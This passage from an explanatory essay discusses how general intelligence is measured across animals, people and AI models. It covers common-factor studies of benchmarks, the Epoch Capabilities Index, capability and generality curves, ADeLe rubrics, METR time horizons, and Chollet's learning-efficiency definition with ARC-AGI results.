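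Poirier and colleagues' average may understate how closely animals' abilities are related. Animals usually complete few trials, which makes their scores noisy, and noisy scores correlate less than the abilities they measure. If chance accounted for half the variation in each task, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. But the average could instead be too high, because a bold or hungry animal may do better at every task that involves exploring for food, without being any cleverer. In Matzel's study, the mice that explored more also tended to learn better.

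Even an undisputed *g* in mice would only let us rank mice against other mice. We could treat each species as one member of a population and look for a factor across species, which might let us rank chimpanzees against lemurs. But we would need tests that are equally fair to animals with hands, paws or beaks.

### A common factor among AI models

AI researchers can look for a general factor by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, whereas Ilić found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, but nobody has assembled a comparable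 set for AI.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from an online repository in March 2024 and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are higher than usual for humans. One reason is that half of the tests had more than 500 questions each, which reduces noise, and fatigue doesn't affect a model's scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Another reason is that the tests were all verbal or mathematical, with nothing spatial. Verbal tests for humans also correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.55 to 0.60.

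They had expected the models' abilities to form four groups, as in the theory of human abilities, but that structure didn't fit the data. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure whether it reflected intelligence or what the models had been taught.

Larger sets of more recent models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current testing, because many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing. Both readings can be true, since a set of similar tests can show a strong common factor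 while giving no information about abilities they don't test.

A strong factor also doesn't imply high ability. Ilić and Gignac stress that *g* appears among people at every level of ability, so a population of weak models could show it as clearly as one of highly capable models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which developed the underlying method with Google DeepMind staff and funding. Few models take every benchmark, so a plain average would favour whichever models took the easy ones. Epoch instead uses *item response theory*, a method that lets schools compare students who sat different exams. In this method,

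expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row below extends the example to a capability of 174.

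| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | about 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to the test's difficulty, but it can't separate very strong models because they all score close to 100 per cent.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, because Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like Celsius, the scale has no true zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15 per cent more capable than one at 130. Epoch does regard the steps as equal, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the formula, in which ten extra points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI. The formula doesn't establish whether those gains are equal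 in any deeper sense.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had just changed its statistical method to give each score a range of plausible values. With the new method, it estimates a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

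The new method can't handle perfect scores, so Epoch replaces 100 per cent with 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the index. If only ARC-AGI is considered, the formula gives a score of 99.9 per cent a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99 per cent. Other benchmarks dilute the effect, but that is more than twice the gap between the two leaders.

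The formula gives each model a single capability, so it would produce a ranking even if there were no common factor. The case for the index therefore depends on how well the formula fits, and it fits most models well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The formula fits specialized models less well, and Epoch AI warns that they may score low overall despite being very capable in their own field.

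The ranking of two general models can change from one domain to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 under the earlier method, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A buyer who needs a model for software engineering would therefore choose Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

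### What remains after the main component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further patterns using *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the lowest were all from OpenAI.

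Krakauer found a much stronger main component, which explained 90 per cent of the variation, but used only five benchmarks, and just 19 models had scores on all of them. None of the five tested vision or operating a computer. After removing the main component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53). Correlations between the tests in one pair and those in the other were strongly negative, as low as −0.80. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides specialized abilities.

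Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. When five benchmarks count almost equally towards the main component, removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to nearly zero, so a model that scores higher than the component predicts on one benchmark must score lower than predicted on others. The correlations between leftover scores must therefore average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average is −0.24. How the benchmarks group together is more informative than the negative signs, but this grouping is based on a tenth of the variation in 19 models.

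Krakauer also suggests that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm the change. But the pattern fits Lee's 2026 finding that the leading models differ by field.

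### Shared data and shared scale

Benchmark scores could correlate because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer tested this explanation by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. All ten correlations stayed positive, and the main component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, down from 90 per cent, so release date explains some of the common factor but not most of it.

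Size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. If size affected scores only through the general factor, and did so linearly, two typical tests would correlate at about 0.66 across all the models and 0.57 among models of the same size. So parameter counts can't fully explain the factor. But they are a crude measure of scale, because a small model can train on more data than a large one, and the study didn't measure total computing power.

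Shared training data is harder to assess. If all models had learned from exactly the same text, that text couldn't explain why some models outperform others, but it could still explain why their abilities correlate. The internet covers law, medicine and programming, so a model that learns more of it will improve at all three. Developers also know the benchmarks and train their models to do well on them.

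Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability requires separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. The richest companies then have the best models at everything, and benchmark results look much the same as in the deep world. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialized training data is perhaps better evidence, although that training might also improve performance on other tasks.

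In the deep world, but not the contingent one, a high index would predict success on a task that no developer has thought of. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

### Putting a human and a machine on one scale

A strong common factor among AI models makes them much easier to rank. When all benchmarks have high loadings on it, people who disagree about how to weight the benchmarks will still mostly agree on the order, and scores on a few benchmarks can predict scores on the rest. Human *g* does the same for people, less precisely. But the two rankings can't be combined, because each gives only a position within its own group. There is no way to convert between a person's score of two standard deviations above the human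 average and a model's ECI of 174.

We could give people the benchmarks and calculate their ECI, but the result would depend on which benchmarks we chose, because Epoch estimates difficulty from what AI models find hard. Suppose that people score 95 per cent on a vision benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and 10 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 120, and that both have a slope of 0.1. The formula puts their capability at about 189 on the vision benchmark and 98 on the mathematics benchmark, with Claude Fable 5.2 between the two at 174. Averaging the two figures would bring back the problem of weights, since the average would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind we included. The scores in this example are invented, but the exam by Kelly and colleagues showed the same mismatch between what people and AI models find hard.

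We could restrict the comparison to tests that rank in the same order of difficulty for people and models. One scale might then work for both, and a large lead on it would be meaningful. However, this restriction would exclude the abilities in which people and models differ most.

Pooling people and models and looking for a new factor wouldn't help either. If people are better at vision and models are better at mathematics, the two abilities could correlate negatively across the pool even if they correlate positively within each group. The main factor might then mostly reflect the difference between people and models.

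## Capability and generality measured against task difficulty

A general factor describes how scores vary across a population, so it can't describe a single agent. But if we know how hard each task is, we can record how often one agent succeeds at each level of difficulty. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues derived two measures from such records. *Capability* is how far up the difficulty scale an agent gets, and *generality* is how completely it covers the tasks below that level.

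### Why even scores can mislead

Consistency of scores across tests is a flawed measure of an agent's generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed with two imaginary agents. Each takes six tests of four questions and gets 15 of the 24 questions right, an average of 0.625. The steady agent scores 50 or 75 per cent on every test. The erratic agent gets full marks on three tests, 75 per cent on one, and zero on the other two. The variance in scores is 0.016 for the steady agent and 0.203 for the erratic one, so by this measure the steady agent is much more general.

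Sorting the same questions by difficulty reverses this impression. The erratic agent does consistently well on easy questions and much worse on hard ones. The steady agent is about equally unreliable at every level, and gets every question in one of the four subject areas wrong, including the easy ones. This didn't show in its test scores because no test consisted mainly of that subject.

### From a curve to two numbers

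Let ψ(*h*) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. A plot of ψ(*h*) against *h* is the agent's *characteristic curve*. The measures are:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*, the area under the curve
- first moment: *M* = ∫ *h* × ψ(*h*) d*h*, which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty
- spread: *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- generality: 1 ÷ *S*

Spread measures how far the agent's successes are from the most compact arrangement possible. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder has a capability of 10 and a first moment of 50, so its spread is √(100 − 100) = 0. If we move some of its successes to harder tasks, leaving gaps among the easier ones, its capability stays the same, but its first moment and spread rise.

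The table shows three invented systems with the same capability.

| System | What it solves | Capability | First moment | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Everything up to 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | Infinite |
| G | Half of everything up to 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| H | Everything from 10 to 20, nothing easier | 10 | 150 | 14.1 | 0.07 |

The average difficulty of a solved task is 5 for F, 10 for G and 15 for H. If harder tasks take proportionally more brain tissue, energy or computation, F needs half the resources G does for the same capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that this is why generality can be an evolutionary advantage. When all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal with limited resources does best to use them on the easy tasks first.

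G's curve doesn't show whether G has a 50% chance of solving each task up to difficulty 20, or solves every verbal task up to that difficulty and no spatial ones. Its spread is 10 in both cases, although we would call only the second system a specialist. We could find out which it is by giving G the same tasks several times.

We can also apply the measures to Systems A, B and C if we treat their scores as limits on one difficulty scale. Suppose A solves every task up to difficulty 70 and none above it, while B solves reasoning and language tasks up to 95, spatial tasks up to 90 and memory tasks up to 20. If there are equal numbers of each kind of task at every level, capability is the average of a system's four limits, and spread is their standard deviation.

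| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | Infinite |
| C | 71.25 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| B | 75 | 31.8 | 0.03 |

C dominates A but is less general, because it improves on A in only one ability. We therefore shouldn't treat generality as a second kind of merit and rank one agent above another only when it leads on both measures. That would leave A and C unranked, even though C can do everything A can. Generality is more useful for judging how far to trust the capability figure. We can infer exactly what A can do from its score of 70, but we couldn't tell from B's score of 75 that its memory is weak.

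This also explains why fully general agents are easy to rank. Suppose two agents are fully general on the same difficulty scale, one with a limit of 10 and the other with a limit of 12. Both solve everything up to 10, and only the second solves the tasks between 10 and 12, so it dominates the first. The same reasoning works for any two limits, so we can rank any two fully general agents by dominance unless they tie.

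Real agents are never fully general, but some come close. If an agent's chance of success falls with difficulty according to a cumulative normal distribution, its spread is the standard deviation of that distribution. An agent with a capability of 10 and a spread of 1 would solve about 98 per cent of tasks at difficulty 8 and 2 per cent at difficulty 12. An agent with the same spread but a capability of 15 would do better on almost every task that either agent sometimes fails.

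### People, programs, monkeys and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1 so that results could be compared across different difficulty scales. An agent scores 1 if it solves everything up to a limit, 0 if its success doesn't depend on difficulty, and below 0 if it does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. If difficulty runs from 0 to 20, System F scores 1, G scores 0 and H scores −1.

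In one study, 496 people were given 23 mazes and had to find the route that collected the most dots. The difficulty of a maze depended on features such as its size and the number of steps needed. People's generality averaged 0.31, and 13 per cent of them had negative scores. A factor analysis of the same results showed no dominant factor, with none explaining more than 12.3 per cent of the variation, even though some individuals were very general.

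The letter-series experiment reused the C-test and its program-based difficulty scale. The 48 people who took it had an average generality of 0.45. Most of the 12 computer programs were less general. Two that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but they solved some hard series of that type while failing simple series of other types. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was in the middle of the human range for both capability and generality.

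For object recognition, the team reanalysed data from 1,472 people, five macaque monkeys and six neural networks. The people and monkeys saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and generality, and one network came second on both. On the easiest pictures, the people and monkeys always scored above 60 per cent, but every network sometimes scored below that. The networks are old, and the pictures covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

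In most of the experiments, generality did not fall as capability rose, although we might have expected it to from Spearman's finding that correlations between tests weaken among abler people. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes, 0.36 among people on the letter series, and 0.92 for object recognition, although the team warned that the design of the last experiment might have caused its high figure. The correlation was negative only for a set of 419 programs that classified iris flowers, and only on one of two difficulty scales.

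An agent can have low generality without being narrow. Ten rats had to pick out a new odour from among those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most rats' success hardly depended on the number of odours, whereas if the task tests how many odours fit in working memory, a rat should do well up to its limit and then fail. The rats may have been inconsistent, or the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat.

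### Eighteen kinds of difficulty

A question in a law exam may require knowledge, reasoning and careful reading, and a single difficulty rating wouldn't show which of these caused a failure. ADeLe, the method introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore uses 18 scales. It works as follows:

1. Experts write a rubric for each scale, which describes every level of demand and gives examples.
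2. A language model applies the rubrics to each question in existing benchmarks, so that every question gets 18 ratings.
3. Testers compare an AI system's right and wrong answers with these ratings. The level at which its performance breaks down on each scale gives its ability profile.
4. Given the ratings of a new question, a statistical predictor estimates the system's chance of answering it correctly.

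The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. For example, if the questions in a supposed test of reasoning also require a lot of knowledge, a low score may only mean that the system lacked that knowledge.

*General Scales* tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. ADeLe predicted success on individual questions better than predictors trained on the questions' text without such scales. Its advantage was clearest on new tasks and new benchmarks, which matter most for comparing general agents because no test can include everything an agent might face. The result is also evidence that the rubrics capture some of what makes questions hard for language models, since otherwise they would not help predict failures. The rubrics might still be wrong for an animal or a very different kind of machine.

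Prunty and colleagues use a language model to rate the questions that will test other models. They argue that this isn't circular, because the rating model only applies a rubric written by human experts, and its ratings don't depend on whether it could answer the question itself. This should work as long as the rubric is clear. But if the rating model fails to detect that a picture is cluttered, it may underestimate how much perception the question requires.

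### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues extended the method to paid work, using their own list of capabilities. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. Combining the profiles with the employees' answers gives a score for how well a system suits a particular job or duty. The employees only had to describe work they already understood, not predict what AI could do, so their answers won't go out of date whenever a company releases a new model.

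The AI systems' levels differed more between capabilities than between model families. Which tasks people give to AI may therefore matter more than which model they use. The employees' activities needed much the same core capabilities. If that holds more widely, agents should be easier to rank by their usefulness at work, because people in different jobs would give the capabilities similar weights.

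But the suitability scores are weighted averages, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a system meets the minimum level a job requires in each ability. If memory had a fifth of the weight and the other three abilities shared the rest equally, System B would score about 79 and System A 70, even if B's memory were too poor for the job. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, not to replace a trial. They also argue that a less capable system may be more useful than a more capable one if its failures are easier to predict, because people can plan around them.

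### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results:

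log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the system's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β describe the system. Each doubling of human time reduces the odds of success by the same factor. The system's *time horizon* is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50 per cent.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Testers can't create a long task by adding up short ones, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. A suitable long task might be fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault.

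*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as about 4 minutes. METR puts GPT-5's at around 2 hours 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

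The longest time horizons are the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few very long tasks and the model had solved most of the others. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It added much longer tasks in November, but the report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

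Human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) calculates that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

A 50 per cent success rate can also be an average over tasks that a system reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. METR found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems, where 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If each attempt were independent and its chance of success depended only on how long the task took people, the figure would be about 60 per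 cent. So these systems are less like a System G that succeeds at random than one that can do some tasks and not others, for reasons that human time doesn't capture.

### When minds find different things hard

All these methods need a difficulty scale, but tasks that are hard for one kind of mind may be easy for another. In the table, which uses invented difficulty levels, a person and a machine each solve every task up to level 2 on their own scale.

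| Task | Difficulty for the person | Difficulty for the machine | Who solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the mugs without steam in a picture | 1 | 4 | Person |
| Retelling a story | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Running a company | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Multiplying eight-digit numbers mentally | 4 | 1 | Machine |

The person and the machine are each fully general on their own difficulty scale, but neither dominates the other. The machine looks like an odd specialist on the person's scale, where it fails the easiest task and solves the hardest, and the person looks just as odd on the machine's scale. We are guaranteed to be able to rank two fully general agents only when one scale suits both.

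METR's data contain a milder version of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI systems, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

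The mismatch seems to be larger for work without clear instructions or automatic marking. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index and compares them with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although newer models came closer to the staff's standard than models from a year earlier.

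One proposed solution is to define difficulty by the task itself, for example by the memory and number of steps it requires. The scale is then the same for every agent and doesn't change when we add new agents to the comparison. This worked fairly well for people on the letter series, whose difficulty ratings came entirely from computation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty for all tasks may be possible. However, the number of steps depends on which operations count as one step. A processor can multiply two large numbers in one operation, while a person needs dozens.

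The iris experiment shows that the choice of difficulty scale can change which program is most capable, even among simple programs. When difficulty was the share of a flower's ten closest lookalikes that belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest capability. When difficulty was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the most capable program was a linear discriminant, which separates species with straight boundaries. Both scales are reasonable and depend only on the flowers.

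ADeLe separates the sources of difficulty. In the example of the person and the machine, counting mugs would rate high on perception and low on calculation, and multiplication would rate the opposite. The person and the machine could then have different profiles on the same scales without either looking odd. But the problem can return within a single scale. Prunty and colleagues set their levels roughly by how many people could meet each demand, so most adults can manage level 1 and only a small minority can manage level 5. If the chimpanzee Ayumu found nine briefly shown numerals as easy as five, a memory scale based on people would overstate the difference in difficulty for him.

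To check for this, we can see whether an agent's success falls steadily as rated difficulty rises. If it does, the scale suits that agent. If it doesn't, as with the rats, either the agent is erratic or the scale is wrong, and we need other evidence to tell which.

Nguyen and Fithian keep human time as a measure without assuming that it reflects difficulty for AI systems as it does for people. They estimate difficulty from the systems' own results, then use the curve relating it to human time to convert between the two. This helps distinguish gains in time horizon that are large for an AI system from those that only look large. The curve may bend again for tasks longer than those already tested, and the conversion is useful only where human time and difficulty for AI systems are closely related. When METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, human time poorly predicted whether AI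 systems would succeed, so a horizon in minutes or hours would mean little there.

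## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

METR's human times come from skilled professionals. Without their training, the same people would have taken much longer or failed, so the times partly reflect how much they had already learned. Some researchers think intelligence is how well an agent learns. On this view, an extra skill is evidence of an agent's intelligence but does not add to it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the agent got the skill.

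This criterion fits our earlier judgements about the secret string, which doesn't help an agent learn anything else, and about better memory, which lets an agent learn more from the same lesson.

### Skill that developers can buy

The best-known version of this idea is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn many other things. We can't infer that a chess program has this ability from its skill, because its developers may have written the skill in or trained the program on millions of games. Chollet says that developers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

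Chollet argues that intelligence is a process and should not be confused with what it produces. Writing a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the researchers. He thinks people miss this distinction when they complain, as they sometimes do, that critics stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine manages it.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet separates a learner, called an *intelligent system*, from the *skill program* that it produces by practising a task. For example, a training algorithm is a learner, and the game-playing network that comes out of it is a skill program. We measure skill by testing the program on new cases, and intelligence by how efficiently the learner produced it. The definition has four main terms:

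- *Scope* is the set of tasks on which we compare learners. We also choose a value, ω, for skill at each task.
- *Priors*, *P*, are what the learner has before it practises, as a share of the information in the shortest adequate solution to the task.
- *Experience*, *E*, is the relevant new information that the learner receives during practice, on the same scale. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps and a slow one takes 100, the last 90 steps count as experience only for the slow one.
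- *Generalization difficulty*, *GD*, is the share of the solution still missing if we have the learner's priors and the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice.

Practice may not be enough to prepare a learner for new cases. Suppose a learner has to label points on a line, and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it labels −0.1 correctly and is better prepared for unexpected points.

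For each task, a learner's score is

ω × skill × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*),

averaged over the ways practice might go, with nothing for those in which it fails to reach the required skill. Its intelligence is the average of these scores over the scope. The amounts of information are Kolmogorov complexities, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so nobody can compute them exactly and they depend on a reference machine.

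System C dominated System A because it reasoned slightly better. Suppose both started with the same priors, but C needed much more training. If we set ω to 1, their reasoning scores are as follows.

| Agent | Skill | *GD* | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| C | 75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 20 |

C's experience can exceed 1 because C needed to see the same information several times. On this measure, A is more than twice as intelligent as C at reasoning, although C is more skilled. Anyone who accepts this result has to give up the rule that a dominant agent always ranks higher.

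C would score even lower if its makers had written most of the solution into it. With priors of 0.9, experience of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.05, its score would be 3.75. Block's lookup table scores zero, because it contains every reply from the start and never has to generalize.

The comparison works here because A and C have similar levels of skill. Early gains often take little experience, so an agent that stopped at a skill of 20 might look very efficient. Chollet therefore recommends choosing a skill level that both agents can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to get there.

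### Intelligence as a rate of change

Wang defines intelligence as the rate of change, *S*′(*t*), of an agent's skill *S*(*t*) at time *t*. An ordinary computer program has a rate of zero, because the same input always leads to the same result. In most machine learning, skill rises during training and then levels off. A system like Wang's NARS is meant to keep learning at a roughly constant rate for as long as it runs.

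The original intelligence quotient was also a kind of rate, since it divided a child's mental age by actual age. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

Measuring learning by time can rank learners differently from measuring it by experience. Suppose a program reaches a given standard at a game in one day by playing a million rounds against itself, while a person reaches the same standard in a year by playing 500. The program gained more skill per day, but the person gained far more per round. Wang's formula uses time, but Wang also describes the rate as how a score "changes with experience", which would favour the person.

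The versions of NARS that Wang considers roughly equal in intelligence may differ only in how they divide resources among memory and input channels. Similarly, if B's makers had started with A and moved resources from memory to reasoning, A and B might be equally intelligent, and we wouldn't need to decide how much memory matters. But a system that forgets most of what it encounters will struggle to learn anything that takes longer than an afternoon, so taking resources from memory eventually lowers the learning rate too.

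### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those that Beger and colleagues gave to AI models. In one task, a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle and then rebounds. The answer must be exactly right, including the size of the grid, and the original rules allowed three tries.

The puzzles are meant to give people and machines similar priors and experience. They contain no words or pictures of real things. They assume only *core knowledge*, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that humans are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. Each task has its own rule and a small, fixed number of examples. Some tasks are kept secret from developers as well as from their systems, because a developer who knew the puzzles could program the solutions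 into the system.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but was much harder for machines. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people solved. This shows that people can solve the tasks without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

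ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead of puzzles. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment with the controls, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs. Because actions are a rough count of experience, this version is the closest to the definition. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

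Scores have risen quickly on all three versions. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, in which systems run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November, scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

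These percentages are easy to misread because a typical person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The baseline is demanding partly because it excludes everyone who failed to complete a level.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to the maximum. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. At least for games of this kind, the model now learns from less experience than the median person who completes them.

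People are still more efficient by other measures. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet chose to measure efficiency in information, but accepts that computation, time, energy or risk may matter more in some settings.

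### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when that record gets too long.

OpenAI had complained in July about the official set-up of the time, which discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the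 output. ARC Prize responded that excluding companies' own settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The table shows ARC-AGI-3 results for four models.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
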